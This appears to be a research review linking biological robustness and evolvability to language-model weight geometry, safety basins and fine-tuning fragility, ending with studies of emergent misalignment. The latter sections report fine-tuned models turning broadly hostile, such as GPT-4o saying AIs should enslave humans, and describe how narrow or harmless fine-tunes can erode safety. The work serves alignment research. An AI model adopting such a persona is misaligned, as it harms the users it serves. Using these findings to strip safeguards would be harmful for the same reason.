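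Zheng, Guo and Wagner (2020) tested this in *Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability*. They put a yellow fluorescent protein into bacteria and evolved it for four rounds under strong selection (only the brightest fifth of cells survived), weak selection (any cell brighter than the background survived) or no selection, with four populations per treatment. All twelve populations then went through four rounds of selection for green fluorescence.

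The strongly selected populations turned green fastest, even though the weakly selected ones had more genetic variety after the first phase. Two mutations caused the change of colour. When the second phase began, neither was more common in the strongly selected populations, and one was significantly rarer. But a protein that acquired either mutation was likely to pick up other, mostly harmful ones, and the strongly selected proteins tolerated these better because they folded more reliably. Zheng and colleagues also randomly mutated all the populations at the end of the first phase. Some of the resulting cells were greener than the original protein, and the strongly selected populations produced 3.8 times as many of these as the weakly selected ones.

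Strong selection had also nearly doubled the yellow brightness, so the proteins' advantage might have come from better fluorescence overall rather than from robustness. Zheng and colleagues separated the two effects for five mutations that improve folding, and attributed more than three quarters of the benefit, on average, to robustness. The experiment needed a high mutation rate to produce results in a reasonable time, and they leave open whether strong selection would have the same advantage at a low rate.

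### Hidden variation

A robust population can contain genetic differences that have no effect now but matter in a new environment or alongside another mutation. Biologists call this cryptic variation. A well-known example involves Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold. When researchers impair it in fruit flies, one strain develops eye defects and another wing defects, depending on the genes each already carried. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* (Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues, 2024) cautions that disrupting almost any gene might reveal hidden differences, so such results don't prove that Hsp90 evolved to hide them.

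In *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme*, Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011) took up the separate question of whether hidden variation speeds adaptation. They used an RNA enzyme, or ribozyme, that cuts a strand of RNA. They evolved two populations of it for ten generations, with about one new mutation per molecule per generation, and kept only molecules that could still cut RNA. Average activity didn't change, but by the end more than 99% of the molecules they sampled had at least one mutation.

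They then gave these populations, and a third started from the original stock, a strand with a sulphur atom at the cutting point. The ribozyme handles such strands poorly. By the fifth generation, the two populations with hidden variation had adapted about eight and six times as fast as the third.

In one population with hidden variation, the most successful new genotype combined four mutations and worked more than twice as fast on the new strand as the original ribozyme. None of the four had given a significant advantage on the old task. After the first ten generations, no sampled molecule had all four, but many had two or three. In the population without hidden variation, hardly any had two, and the full combination was still very rare after eight generations on the new strand.

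Hayden and colleagues showed that neutral variation can help if a population has had time to accumulate it. They did not compare a robust molecule with a fragile one, since all three populations descended from the same robust ribozyme. In the fluorescent proteins, weak selection also let variation build up, but much of it was harmful, and the extra variety didn't make up for the damage.

### Programs that copy themselves

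Computer simulations can follow adaptation for thousands of generations. In *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, Elena and Sanjuán (2008) used Avida, a virtual world where programs of 100 instructions copy themselves with occasional errors. Programs that perform rewarded logic operations get more processing time, so they tend to leave more copies. Elena and Sanjuán evolved 180 lineages under different mutation rates and population sizes, and kept 62 programs that could all perform the same four operations. In the most robust program, 57% of single mutations were harmful, compared with 89% in the most fragile.

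The two programs, one fragile and one robust, each founded 50 populations of 10,000 in an environment that rewarded four more operations. At a rate of 0.3 mutations per program per generation, the fragile populations led for about 50 generations and the robust ones led afterwards. At a tenth of that rate, the robust populations took about 650 generations to pull ahead.

The early disadvantage is odd because beneficial mutations were more common in the robust program, at 6.6% of all single mutations in the new environment compared with 0.3%. Elena and Sanjuán's explanation is that harmful mutations do less damage in a robust program, so selection removes them more slowly. Avida programs reproduce asexually, so a beneficial mutation can spread only together with any harmful ones in the same program.

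The robust populations' later advantage was less reliable. In a more complex environment, which rewarded 77 operations, the fragile populations led after 100 generations at every mutation rate. After 5,000 generations, the robust ones had overtaken them only at the higher rates. Elena and Sanjuán also ran one population from each of the 62 programs. In the simpler environment, the correlation between robustness and adaptation settled at 0.10 to 0.17, depending on the mutation rate. In the complex one, it was slightly negative at the lowest and highest rates. With 62 programs, a correlation must be at least about 0.25 to be distinguishable from chance, so the evidence for a general long-term benefit is weak.

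### Viruses that gave opposite answers

*Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus* (McBride, Ogbunugafor and Turner, 2008) compared 12 robust and 12 fragile strains of φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. The fragile strains came from populations that had spent 300 generations infecting cells in groups of two or three. Viruses in the same cell share proteins, so one virus's working protein can make up for another's defective one. This weakens selection for each virus to be robust by itself. The robust strains came from populations in which nearly every virus had infected a cell alone.

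The researchers then grew all 24 strains for 50 generations, heating them every fifth generation to 45°C for five minutes, which stops about 80% of ordinary φ6 from infecting cells. At the start, about 14% of each group survived the heat. By the end, survival had risen significantly more in the robust group (P = 0.016). One weakness is that the difference in robustness between the two groups was not statistically significant, although it had been in the 60 strains from which McBride and colleagues drew them. In *Evolvability and robustness in populations of RNA virus Φ6*, Goldhill, Lee and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in whole populations, where the robust ones evolved heat tolerance faster and ended with more of it.

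Stability had the opposite effect in *Viral protein instability enhances host-range evolvability*, by Strobel, Horwitz and Meyer (2022). Phage λ, another virus of bacteria, normally attaches to a protein called LamB on the cell surface, but it can evolve to use a second one, OmpF. The researchers took an unstable λ that could use OmpF and removed one of the mutations it needed for this. They then made two stabilised versions by adding one mutation to each. All six populations of the unstable virus regained the use of OmpF within one or two days. Most of the stabilised populations didn't regain it during the ten-day experiment, and those that did took six to ten days.

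Sequencing showed that the unstable virus needed one mutation and the stabilised versions needed a second, destabilising one. Strobel and colleagues propose that an unstable attachment protein folds into more than one shape, some of which fit OmpF, but they did not measure the shapes directly. Seven of the eight stable variants they tested adapted more slowly than the unstable virus. The eighth adapted just as quickly but grew the slowest of all.

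The unstable virus had a head start because it was one mutation away from a virus that already used OmpF. Strobel and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison from two mutations away. All six unstable populations evolved to use OmpF within two days, but only one of the six stabilised populations did so at all. This makes the head start a less likely explanation for the difference, although both starting points still lay on a route that λ had originally taken by becoming less stable.

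Other viruses have also adapted better when they were fragile. Strobel and colleagues cite an experiment in which less robust variants of vesicular stomatitis virus adapted better to a new type of cell. *Why are viral genomes so fragile?* describes a similar result for poliovirus in hosts that were harder to infect. In that experiment, frequent co-infection produced the robust populations, the reverse of what happened in φ6.

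### When robustness helps and when it hinders

The P450 and λ experiments differ most clearly in what the new function required. P450 had to keep its fold while gaining a feature that strained it, so extra stability helped. In λ, the new function seems to have required a looser fold, so a stabilised protein first had to lose its extra stability. If personas behave similarly, a stable persona might make it easier to add a skill that is compatible with it, but harder to make a correction that requires changing part of it.

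As the theory predicts, robustness took time to help. The robust Avida programs fell behind at first, and stayed behind longer when mutations were rarer, while the ribozymes had ten generations to build up variation before their task changed. The founder's robustness may also fade before it helps. In Avida, the robust program's descendants lost about a quarter of their robustness in 100 generations. Robustness seems to fade faster in RNA, where Elena and Sanjuán say its effect is predictable only in the very short term.

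A population also needs a route from its current network of genotypes to a better one. *Graph-based representations in modern protein science* (Matthews, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026) describes neutral networks as densely connected inside but sparsely connected to one another. For example, the enzyme TEM-1 can evolve strong resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime through five mutations. These could occur in 120 orders, but only 18 are viable. Robustness within a network is of little use to a population that cannot leave it. However, the paper also shows a much larger map, for a different enzyme, that remains navigable.

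The effect of robustness on evolvability also depends on its source. A protein can tolerate damage because it is stable, or the cell can compensate for the damage by making many copies of the protein. In *Low protein expression enhances phenotypic evolvability by intensifying selection on folding stability*, Karve, Dasmeh and colleagues (2022) evolved a green fluorescent protein towards cyan. More variants with folding defects survived in cells that made a lot of the protein, which made the protein less evolvable.

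Finally, a system can be both robust and evolvable if it responds little to small changes and strongly to larger ones. In *Nonlinear Dynamics in Gene Regulation Promote Robustness and Evolvability of Gene Expression*, Steinacher, Bates and colleagues (2016) simulated millions of versions of two simple gene circuits. When a circuit's output changed roughly in proportion to its input, robustness and evolvability traded off almost perfectly. This is partly by definition, since they measured robustness as insensitivity to change and evolvability as the spread of outputs that mutations produced. In circuits with a sharp threshold, however, small mutations had little effect and larger ones produced very different outputs. Protein stability has a similar threshold, because a protein stays folded until a mutation destabilizes it by more than its stability margin.

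## Do a language model's weights behave like a neutral network?

Many different weight settings can give a language model almost the same behaviour, just as many RNA sequences fold into the same structure. The space of possible weights is fairly similar in geometry to the space of RNA sequences. But the biologists' argument that a stable form gives a population room to explore mostly doesn't apply to language models, because fine-tuning moves through weights very differently from how a population moves through genotypes.

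### Weights as a genotype

| Evolution | Language model |
|---|---|
| Genotype | The full set of weights |
| Phenotype | The model's behaviour on a chosen set of prompts |
| Mutation | A small change to the weights |
| Neutral mutation | A change to the weights that leaves the behaviour alone |
| Neutral network | A connected region of weights that all give the same behaviour |

Whether a change to the weights is neutral depends on the prompts, since the same change might make a model ruder without affecting its arithmetic. Weights also vary continuously, so a model has no fixed list of neighbours, and the neutral network is a region of possible weights. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) similarly describes biological neutral networks as extended, nearly flat regions of a fitness landscape. The usual landscape in machine learning shows how the loss, a number that falls as a model's predictions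 improve, varies with the weights.

Some weight changes are exactly neutral. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) explains that reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the model's function intact. But reordering wouldn't bring any new functions within reach, because the reordered model has the same neighbours as the original, with the neuron labels swapped. This resembles the case in Draghi and colleagues' model where every phenotype is already within reach and neutral mutations add nothing.

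### Paths and basins

Two copies of a network trained from different random starting weights usually end up far apart in weight space. Models on the straight line between them often perform badly, but researchers can often find a curved path along which every model performs well. This property is called mode connectivity, and the early evidence for it came from image classifiers. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) introduced a search method that finds such paths in a wider range of architectures, and *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) extended the finding to generative models.

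*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) applied the search to small models that add numbers modulo 97. Accuracy stayed above 99.85% along the whole path, and ten repetitions gave similar results. The paper conjectures that all the good solutions form a single connected region. But a search algorithm built the path, so even if the conjecture is true, the result doesn't show that ordinary training would move along it. Two chatbots with the same loss could also have different personas.

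A basin is a region around one trained model. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) introduced the "safety basin", which *AsFT* (2025) defines as the range of random weight changes within which the success rate of attacks on the model stays below a threshold. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues measured several basins by adding random noise to every weight. In Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed perfect up to a noise scale of 0.001, and the scores for maths and general knowledge didn't change up to 0.0015. Coding was more fragile. Its score fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Larger models had wider basins. Those of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen were nearly twice as wide as those of the 7-billion-parameter model, and the half-billion-parameter model barely had any.

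A basin's floor is flat partly because Chen and colleagues scored each answer as right or wrong. When they used the model's probabilities instead, the landscape became a smooth slope. Inside a basin, the wording of responses often changed while the final answer stayed correct. A persona consists partly of wording and manner, so its basin may be narrower than these benchmarks suggest.

Random noise is also a mild test. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, every ability collapsed after a very small step. Fine-tuning fell between these extremes. The direction of Qwen's official follow-up training behaved much like a random one, while training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, took the model out of the basin sooner. Ten training steps on harmful requests destroyed the model's safety, but its other scores stayed about the same.

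### How far a step changes behaviour

For small changes, a standard formula gives the effect of a step on behaviour. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use it to measure damage to safety:

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta$ | The list of all the model's weights |
| $\Delta\theta$ | The change to each weight, as a column of numbers |
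| $\Delta\theta^{\top}$ | The same numbers as a row, so that the product is a single number |
| $F$ | The Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the model's answer probabilities respond to changes in the weights, averaged over the chosen prompts |
| KL | The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new answer probabilities are from the old ones and is zero when they match |

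Along any one direction, $F$ reduces to a single number, the curvature $c$. A step of length $s$ changes behaviour by a divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}cs^2$. For a step of length 0.1, this is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 0.01 = 0.5$ in a direction with curvature 100, and 0.005 in a direction with curvature 1. If a model could only refuse or comply, and refused 90% of the time, a divergence of 0.005 could mean that its refusal rate falls to about 87%, and a divergence of 0.5 could mean that it falls to about 43%. The formula becomes less accurate as the change grows, so the divergence of 0.5 is a rough estimate.

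A persona that is flat in every direction is both stable and slow to retrain. If its curvature were 1 in every direction instead of 100, the same random disturbance would do a hundredth of the damage, but a deliberate correction worth 0.5 would have to move the weights a distance of 1 instead of 0.1. The model's answers would be a tenth as sensitive to the weights, so plain gradient descent would take steps a tenth as long, and each unit of distance would have a tenth of the effect. Retraining would therefore start out about 100 times slower. With AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, the factor would be closer to ten because AdamW rescales its steps. A developer could raise the learning rate to compensate, but other fine-tunes at that rate would also disturb the persona more.

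Real models aren't equally flat in every direction. The formula gives a different value for each set of prompts, so a direction can matter a lot for a task and very little for the persona. An invented example has two such directions:

| | Curvature for the task | Curvature for the persona | Task change after a step of 0.1 | Persona change after a step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
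| Direction B | 1 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Training on the task moves the model mainly along A, so it learns quickly and its persona barely changes. Training on the persona moves the model along B, which still changes the persona easily. Stability and retraining therefore conflict little in this model, as long as the two directions stay separate. But the separation doesn't protect against harmful data aimed at the persona, which would move the model along B just as corrective data would.

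### When longer pretraining makes weights fragile

Stability and adaptability can also fall together. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pretraining. (This is Jacob Springer, not the Max Springer who led the work on alignment collapse.) Before tuning, the copy that had seen 3 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, was better than the copy that had seen 2.3 trillion. After tuning, it was over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks and up to 3% worse at following instructions, which was the purpose of the tuning. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

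They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive as pretraining continues. In small models they trained from scratch, adding a fixed amount of noise to the weights did more damage the longer the model had been pretrained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Lowering the rate reduced the damage, but the model could then learn the new task poorly. OLMo models with 7 billion parameters didn't show the effect at up to 3 trillion tokens.

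"Harder to fine-tune" here means that fine-tuning gives a worse result, not that the model resists change. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) describe overtrained models as more plastic, meaning they learn new features and forget old ones more readily. A model can be both more plastic and harder to fine-tune, because one whose behaviour changes easily can also lose what it already knew.

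Rofin and colleagues argue that the sensitivity comes from lowering the learning rate, which developers usually do towards the end of pretraining. In SmolLM3-3B, sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply once the rate fell. Forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The amount of pretraining text probably matters as well, because Springer, Goyal and colleagues lowered the rate to zero for all their small models and still found more sensitivity in those pretrained for longer.

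Chen and colleagues found the opposite trend in a 127-million-parameter model, whose basin widened as pretraining went on. The amount of training may explain the difference. Their model was trained on about 160 tokens per parameter, eight times the customary 20, whereas OLMo-1B at 3 trillion tokens had been trained on roughly 3,000 per parameter.

Developers can also make a model less sensitive without making it a worse learner. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with a method that steers the weights towards flat regions of the loss. Each step moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the update there, and applies it to the original weights. The researchers then fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model on computer code. At the same fine-tuning loss, its loss on ordinary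 text had risen by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a conventionally trained model.

The method also worked when Watts and colleagues applied it late, training an OLMo-2 model on 50 billion more tokens after its first 4 trillion. The model then forgot 31% less after training on maths and 40% less when they stored its weights at 4-bit precision. These models were more stable and still learned the new task equally well, as the formula predicts if the new task and the old abilities depend on partly different directions. Nobody in this work measured a persona, which may behave differently from general ability on text.

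### How a harmless fine-tune can bend towards damage

Springer, Lee and colleagues ask why fine-tuning on harmless data so often weakens a model's safety. Safety seems to depend on a small part of the weights. In an experiment they cite, removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed it, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect. In a model with billions of weights, an update for an unrelated task ought not to affect such a small part.

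For a random step of length $s$ in a model with $n$ weights, the expected damage is $s^2/(2n)$ times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Suppose a model has a billion weights, with curvature 100 in 1,000 directions and zero in the rest. The expected damage from a random step of length 0.1 is 0.0000005. A step of the same length along one of those 1,000 directions does 0.5, a million times as much. This is why a persona can survive a lot of random noise and still be vulnerable to a short fine-tune.

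Real updates aren't random, and their direction changes as training proceeds. If $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and $t$ is training time (roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), the weights move by

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + \dots$$

The $t$ term describes straight-line movement in the initial direction, and the $t^2$ term describes how the path bends. In the second term, $(\nabla g)\,g$ measures how the gradient changes along its own direction. Even if the straight-line movement avoids the directions that safety depends on, the bend can move the model along them.

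Springer, Lee and colleagues prove a theorem about this case. It assumes that safety is concentrated in a few directions of high curvature, that the initial gradient has almost no component in them, and that the bend points into them with at least a certain strength. Movement into these directions then grows with the square of training time, $t^2$. Damage grows with the square of that movement, so early in training it grows at least as fast as $t^4$. Doubling the training time multiplies this minimum damage by 16, so a fine-tune could look safe for a while and then fail quickly.

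The proof also assumes that the model starts out perfectly aligned, that the landscape is smooth, and that training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. According to the paper, weaker versions of the perfect-alignment assumption would be enough. The result covers only an initial stretch of training, of unspecified length. The paper calls fragile alignment an intrinsic property of gradient descent, but the theorem supports this only where the three conditions hold.

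In experiments, they found the predicted concentration of curvature in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They also put the weight changes from seven fine-tunes into the curvature formula. The resulting score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones when fine-tuning updated all the weights, but it showed no clear relation to harm with LoRA. The fourth-power law remains untested because measuring the bend itself required too much computation.

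The same harmless data also affected different models very differently. After LoRA training on 100 maths problems, the harmfulness of Qwen's answers rose from 1.24 to 3.63 on a scale of 1 to 5, while Llama's stayed at about 1.1. Fine-tuning evidently doesn't cause this damage for every model and task, but a developer who checks that it starts in a safe direction can't assume that it will continue in one.

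### Blind search near a trained model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, came closest to imitating evolution. They copied Qwen2.5 models, added random noise to each copy's weights, and tested the copies on tasks such as maths, coding and chemistry. The share of copies that beat the original grew with model size, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The copies that improved most at one task tended to get worse at others.

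The researchers then kept the best 50 of several thousand copies and had them vote on each answer. In most tests, this matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same training compute. However, the reinforcement-learning models usually answered only once, and they also improved when several of their answers were put to a vote. Some of the gain was superficial. On a set of school maths problems, a 3-billion-parameter model gained 19.0 percentage points from putting its answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving problems it had previously got wrong.

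The variety among altered copies depended on what the original network had learned. In a smaller experiment, Gan and Isola trained networks to continue curves. When the training data included several kinds of curve, altered copies continued a test line in many different ways. When the data contained only straight lines, the network continued the line almost perfectly and its altered copies hardly differed. This resembles the biological condition that different genotypes must have different neighbours, since noise produces useful variety only if different behaviours are nearby.

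So larger models seem to have both wider basins and more useful neighbours, which resembles Wagner's finding that robust phenotypes are more evolvable. The evidence for a causal link between the two is weak, because larger models differ from small ones in many other ways. Chen and colleagues widened a model's basin without changing its size, by adding noise to its weights during pretraining. The model forgot less after fine-tuning, but they didn't check whether it had more useful neighbours. Gan and Isola made each copy with a single random jump from the starting model, so their experiment didn't test whether neutral drift brings new abilities within reach. They suggest that different personalities might also lie near a trained model, but they didn't look for them.

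### What survives of the biological argument

Ordinary fine-tuning needs much less drift than evolution does. Mutations occur whether or not they would help, so a population may have to drift until the right phenotype is one mutation away. Gradient descent calculates a direction that improves the score, and such a direction is usually available from the start. It can also find the rare damaging directions that random noise would miss.

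Developers also usually train one model rather than a population. In van Nimwegen and colleagues' theory, a population becomes more robust because individuals with many neutral neighbours lose fewer offspring. This mechanism doesn't apply to a single model, which has no offspring, but training may have a similar effect in another way. Chen and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the randomness of gradient descent pushes a model towards flatter regions, though Rofin and colleagues' findings suggest that lowering the learning rate partly reverses this.

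Fine-tuning also allows less time for drift. Hayden and colleagues' ribozymes built up hidden variation for ten generations before their task changed. A fine-tune is short, moves the weights only slightly, and pulls them towards its target from the start. Chen and colleagues argue that it needs to move them less in larger models. That leaves little opportunity for neutral drift, so the claim that a stable persona would help a model explore has almost no support.

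The argument about a margin of stability is stronger. Bloom and colleagues' stable enzyme could accept useful mutations that made the fragile version unfold, and it didn't need drift to do so. The curvature formula implies something similar for a persona. If a developer will tolerate a persona change of 0.005, a fine-tune can take a step of length 0.1 where the persona's curvature is 1, but only 0.01 where it is 100. In this example, a persona that is flatter along the directions a task needs would let the fine-tune move ten times as far to learn the task. This is an inference, and the closest experimental support is Watts and colleagues' finding that flatter models forget less while learning equally well.

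The margin helps only with changes that can be made without altering the persona. A correction has to alter the persona, so extra flatness in the directions the weights must move would slow the correction, as extra stability slowed the λ viruses.

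## Why can narrow fine-tuning change the whole persona?

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it hostile to people. Asked for its philosophical thoughts, the model said that AIs should enslave humans, although its training examples contained nothing like this. A common explanation for this emergent misalignment is that many behaviours depend on the same few directions in a model's activations, so training that changes one behaviour changes the others too. If so, training a model on one good behaviour should also improve others.

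### The first experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with an ordinary programming task, such as copying a file, and the assistant replied with flawed code and no warning (Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, 2025). The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model (Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence*, 2026, a press release for the version in *Nature*). *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the researchers had chosen those eight questions for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

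In the most important control, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but users had asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. Broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it. On the persona account, the request changes what the code implies about the assistant. Someone who gives a user insecure code without saying so is probably malicious, unless the user asked for it, in which case they are probably just being helpful.

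A referee suggested a simpler explanation in the *Peer Review File* for the *Nature* paper. The mention of a class could act as a cue, and the model could learn to behave badly only when the cue is present, which would not require it to infer anyone's motives. Betley and colleagues responded by citing later work that had found persona-like features inside misaligned models.

The effect is more than a loss of refusals, because models trained to comply with harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often. It also doesn't require assistant training, because base models became misaligned too, although the researchers could only test them by asking for code templates.

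### How the picture changed

Insecure code produces emergent misalignment fairly weakly, and other groups got stronger effects from bad advice. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of test prompts, respectively. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports broad misalignment after fine-tuning on incorrect answers in eight subjects, including car maintenance and maths. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than obvious ones.

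Susceptibility also varies greatly between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, but only 2 of their 12 open models became misaligned in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were more susceptible in general (a correlation of 0.67). Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, and they averaged over 13 datasets rather than relying on code. Across their eight models, insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, but it still increased discriminatory answers, which those questions hardly detect.

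The format of the fine-tuning data also affects how much misalignment it produces. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad advice as code without changing its content. For example, a bad answer about blood donation became a function that returned the same answer. They also rewrote insecure code as advice. Across these comparisons, the code versions produced on average roughly half as much misalignment as the advice versions.

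### How one task can reach every behaviour

Wang and colleagues' explanation, like the persona selection model, starts from the characters a model learned in pretraining, some of them malicious. When fine-tuning rewards bad answers in one subject, it strengthens a malicious character because doing so makes those answers more likely. That character also affects answers about money, marriage and politics, so these get worse too.

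A small invented model shows why the gradient does this. Suppose the tendency to give bad answers in subject $i$ is

$$s_i = a\,p + b\,d_i ,$$

where $p$ is a persona variable that every subject uses, $d_i$ affects only subject $i$, and $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two influences. Gradient descent on subject 1 changes $p$ in proportion to $a$ and $d_1$ in proportion to $b$. The trained tendency $s_1$ therefore rises in proportion to $a^2 + b^2$, and the tendency in every other subject rises in proportion to $a^2$. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 1, the other subjects get 80% as much worse as the trained one, although the training data never mentioned them. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, they get only 20% as much worse.

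Wang and colleagues looked for something like $p$ in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, each active on only a few inputs. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They strengthened or weakened these features one at a time. The feature with the most control over misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

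This feature also separated every misaligned model in their main comparison from every aligned one. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the misalignment tests detected anything. Several other features among the ten most influential were related to sarcasm, and different datasets activated different combinations of features. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that weakening the toxic feature almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in one trained on bad legal information.

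### Blocking the persona during training

Wang and colleagues found their features by examining models that were already misaligned. Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, from July 2026, extracted a candidate structure before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same text twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt that described them as careful. Because only the prompt changed, the difference in activations reflected how it described the speaker.

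Nadaf repeated this in four subjects, including code, and summarised each subject's differences with four directions out of a possible 5,120. The four sets overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical and chance would give less than 0.001. Nadaf then combined them into a shared subspace (a small set of directions) and tested the effect of removing or adding it.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
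|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Subspace removed from the activations throughout training | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same size removed throughout training | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace removed only after training | about a third fewer than without removal |
| Subspace added to the original model, at the highest dose that kept answers coherent | 45.4% |

The random control makes it unlikely that just any interference of this size would have prevented misalignment. The result after training is harder to interpret. By then, the model may have had other ways to express misalignment, or removal may be a weaker intervention.

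Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the bad behaviour in the subject it was training on, with its score for that behaviour falling from 0.90 to zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can learn the narrow lesson while the persona stays fixed. The intervention may even have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character, but Nadaf did not test this.

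Nadaf also measured the curvature of the weight directions that misaligned fine-tunes had used. Their total curvature was about seven times that of a random set of the same size, so a small change in the weights may be enough to change a persona. However, Nadaf did not measure the directions that harmless fine-tunes use, which might have just as much curvature.

### Why the narrow lesson is harder to learn

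A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise stay the same. In the invented model, this would mean changing $d_1$ and leaving $p$ alone. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, raising $s_1$ by 1 this way requires raising $d_1$ by 1. Gradient descent reaches the same score by raising $p$ by 0.4 and $d_1$ by 0.2, a total distance of 0.45. The general solution requires a smaller change because the shared variable $p$ affects the answer more than $d_1$ does.

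Soligo and colleagues (2026) argued that real models behave similarly, and that general misalignment is easier to induce than the task-specific kind. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that adding a penalty based on KL divergence can produce narrow misalignment without the general kind. Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce this result by itself. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different learning schedules on one narrow fine-tune and found no strong run that stayed better aligned in general while fitting the training data equally well.

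A reinforcement learning experiment offers indirect support. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded bad answers, and the model became broadly misaligned, even though a single score carries much less information than a written example. They concluded that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

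The size of the adapter might also matter. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, suggested that a small LoRA adapter has little capacity for learning a new skill, so training amplifies an existing character instead. In tests of 18 adapter ranks from 2 to 512, the model kept improving at the coding task as rank rose, but misalignment peaked at about rank 50 and then declined. This fits the idea that extra capacity makes the narrow solution easier to reach. But only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions. Limited capacity also can't be the whole cause, because training all the weights produced emergent misalignment too, according to work cited in the *Peer Review File*.

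### One shared direction or several?

Li and colleagues dispute that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil persona on all prompts. They used the original model's activations to measure each test prompt's distance from the average training prompt. After harmful fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero. They did not find the same pattern when they prompted a model to act evil instead of fine-tuning it.

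They also compared the internal direction associated with misalignment in different fine-tunes of the model Olmo. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

This is good evidence against a single direction that controls every case, but weaker evidence against shared directions in general, since the advice datasets did share one. Part of the distance effect may also come from the prompts, because open-ended questions, which leave more room for a malicious answer, tended to be closer to the advice datasets. That can't explain the insecure-code result, where Li and colleagues found no such tendency.

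Nadaf's results are partly compatible with those of Li and colleagues. Both found agreement between the internal changes in models trained on advice, the only kind of finished model Nadaf compared (there were three). Their results differ on code, which fitted Nadaf's shared subspace almost as well as the other subjects did. However, Nadaf derived that subspace from prompts about the speaker, while Li and colleagues derived their directions from fine-tuned models. Code may therefore share a representation of character with advice even though training on code changes the model in another way.

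### A different character or a damaged cast?

Under the persona selection model, emergent misalignment is a reweighting in which the Assistant becomes more like a malicious character, while the language model's ability to play other characters stays intact. Costa and Vicente propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning also damages the language model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent.

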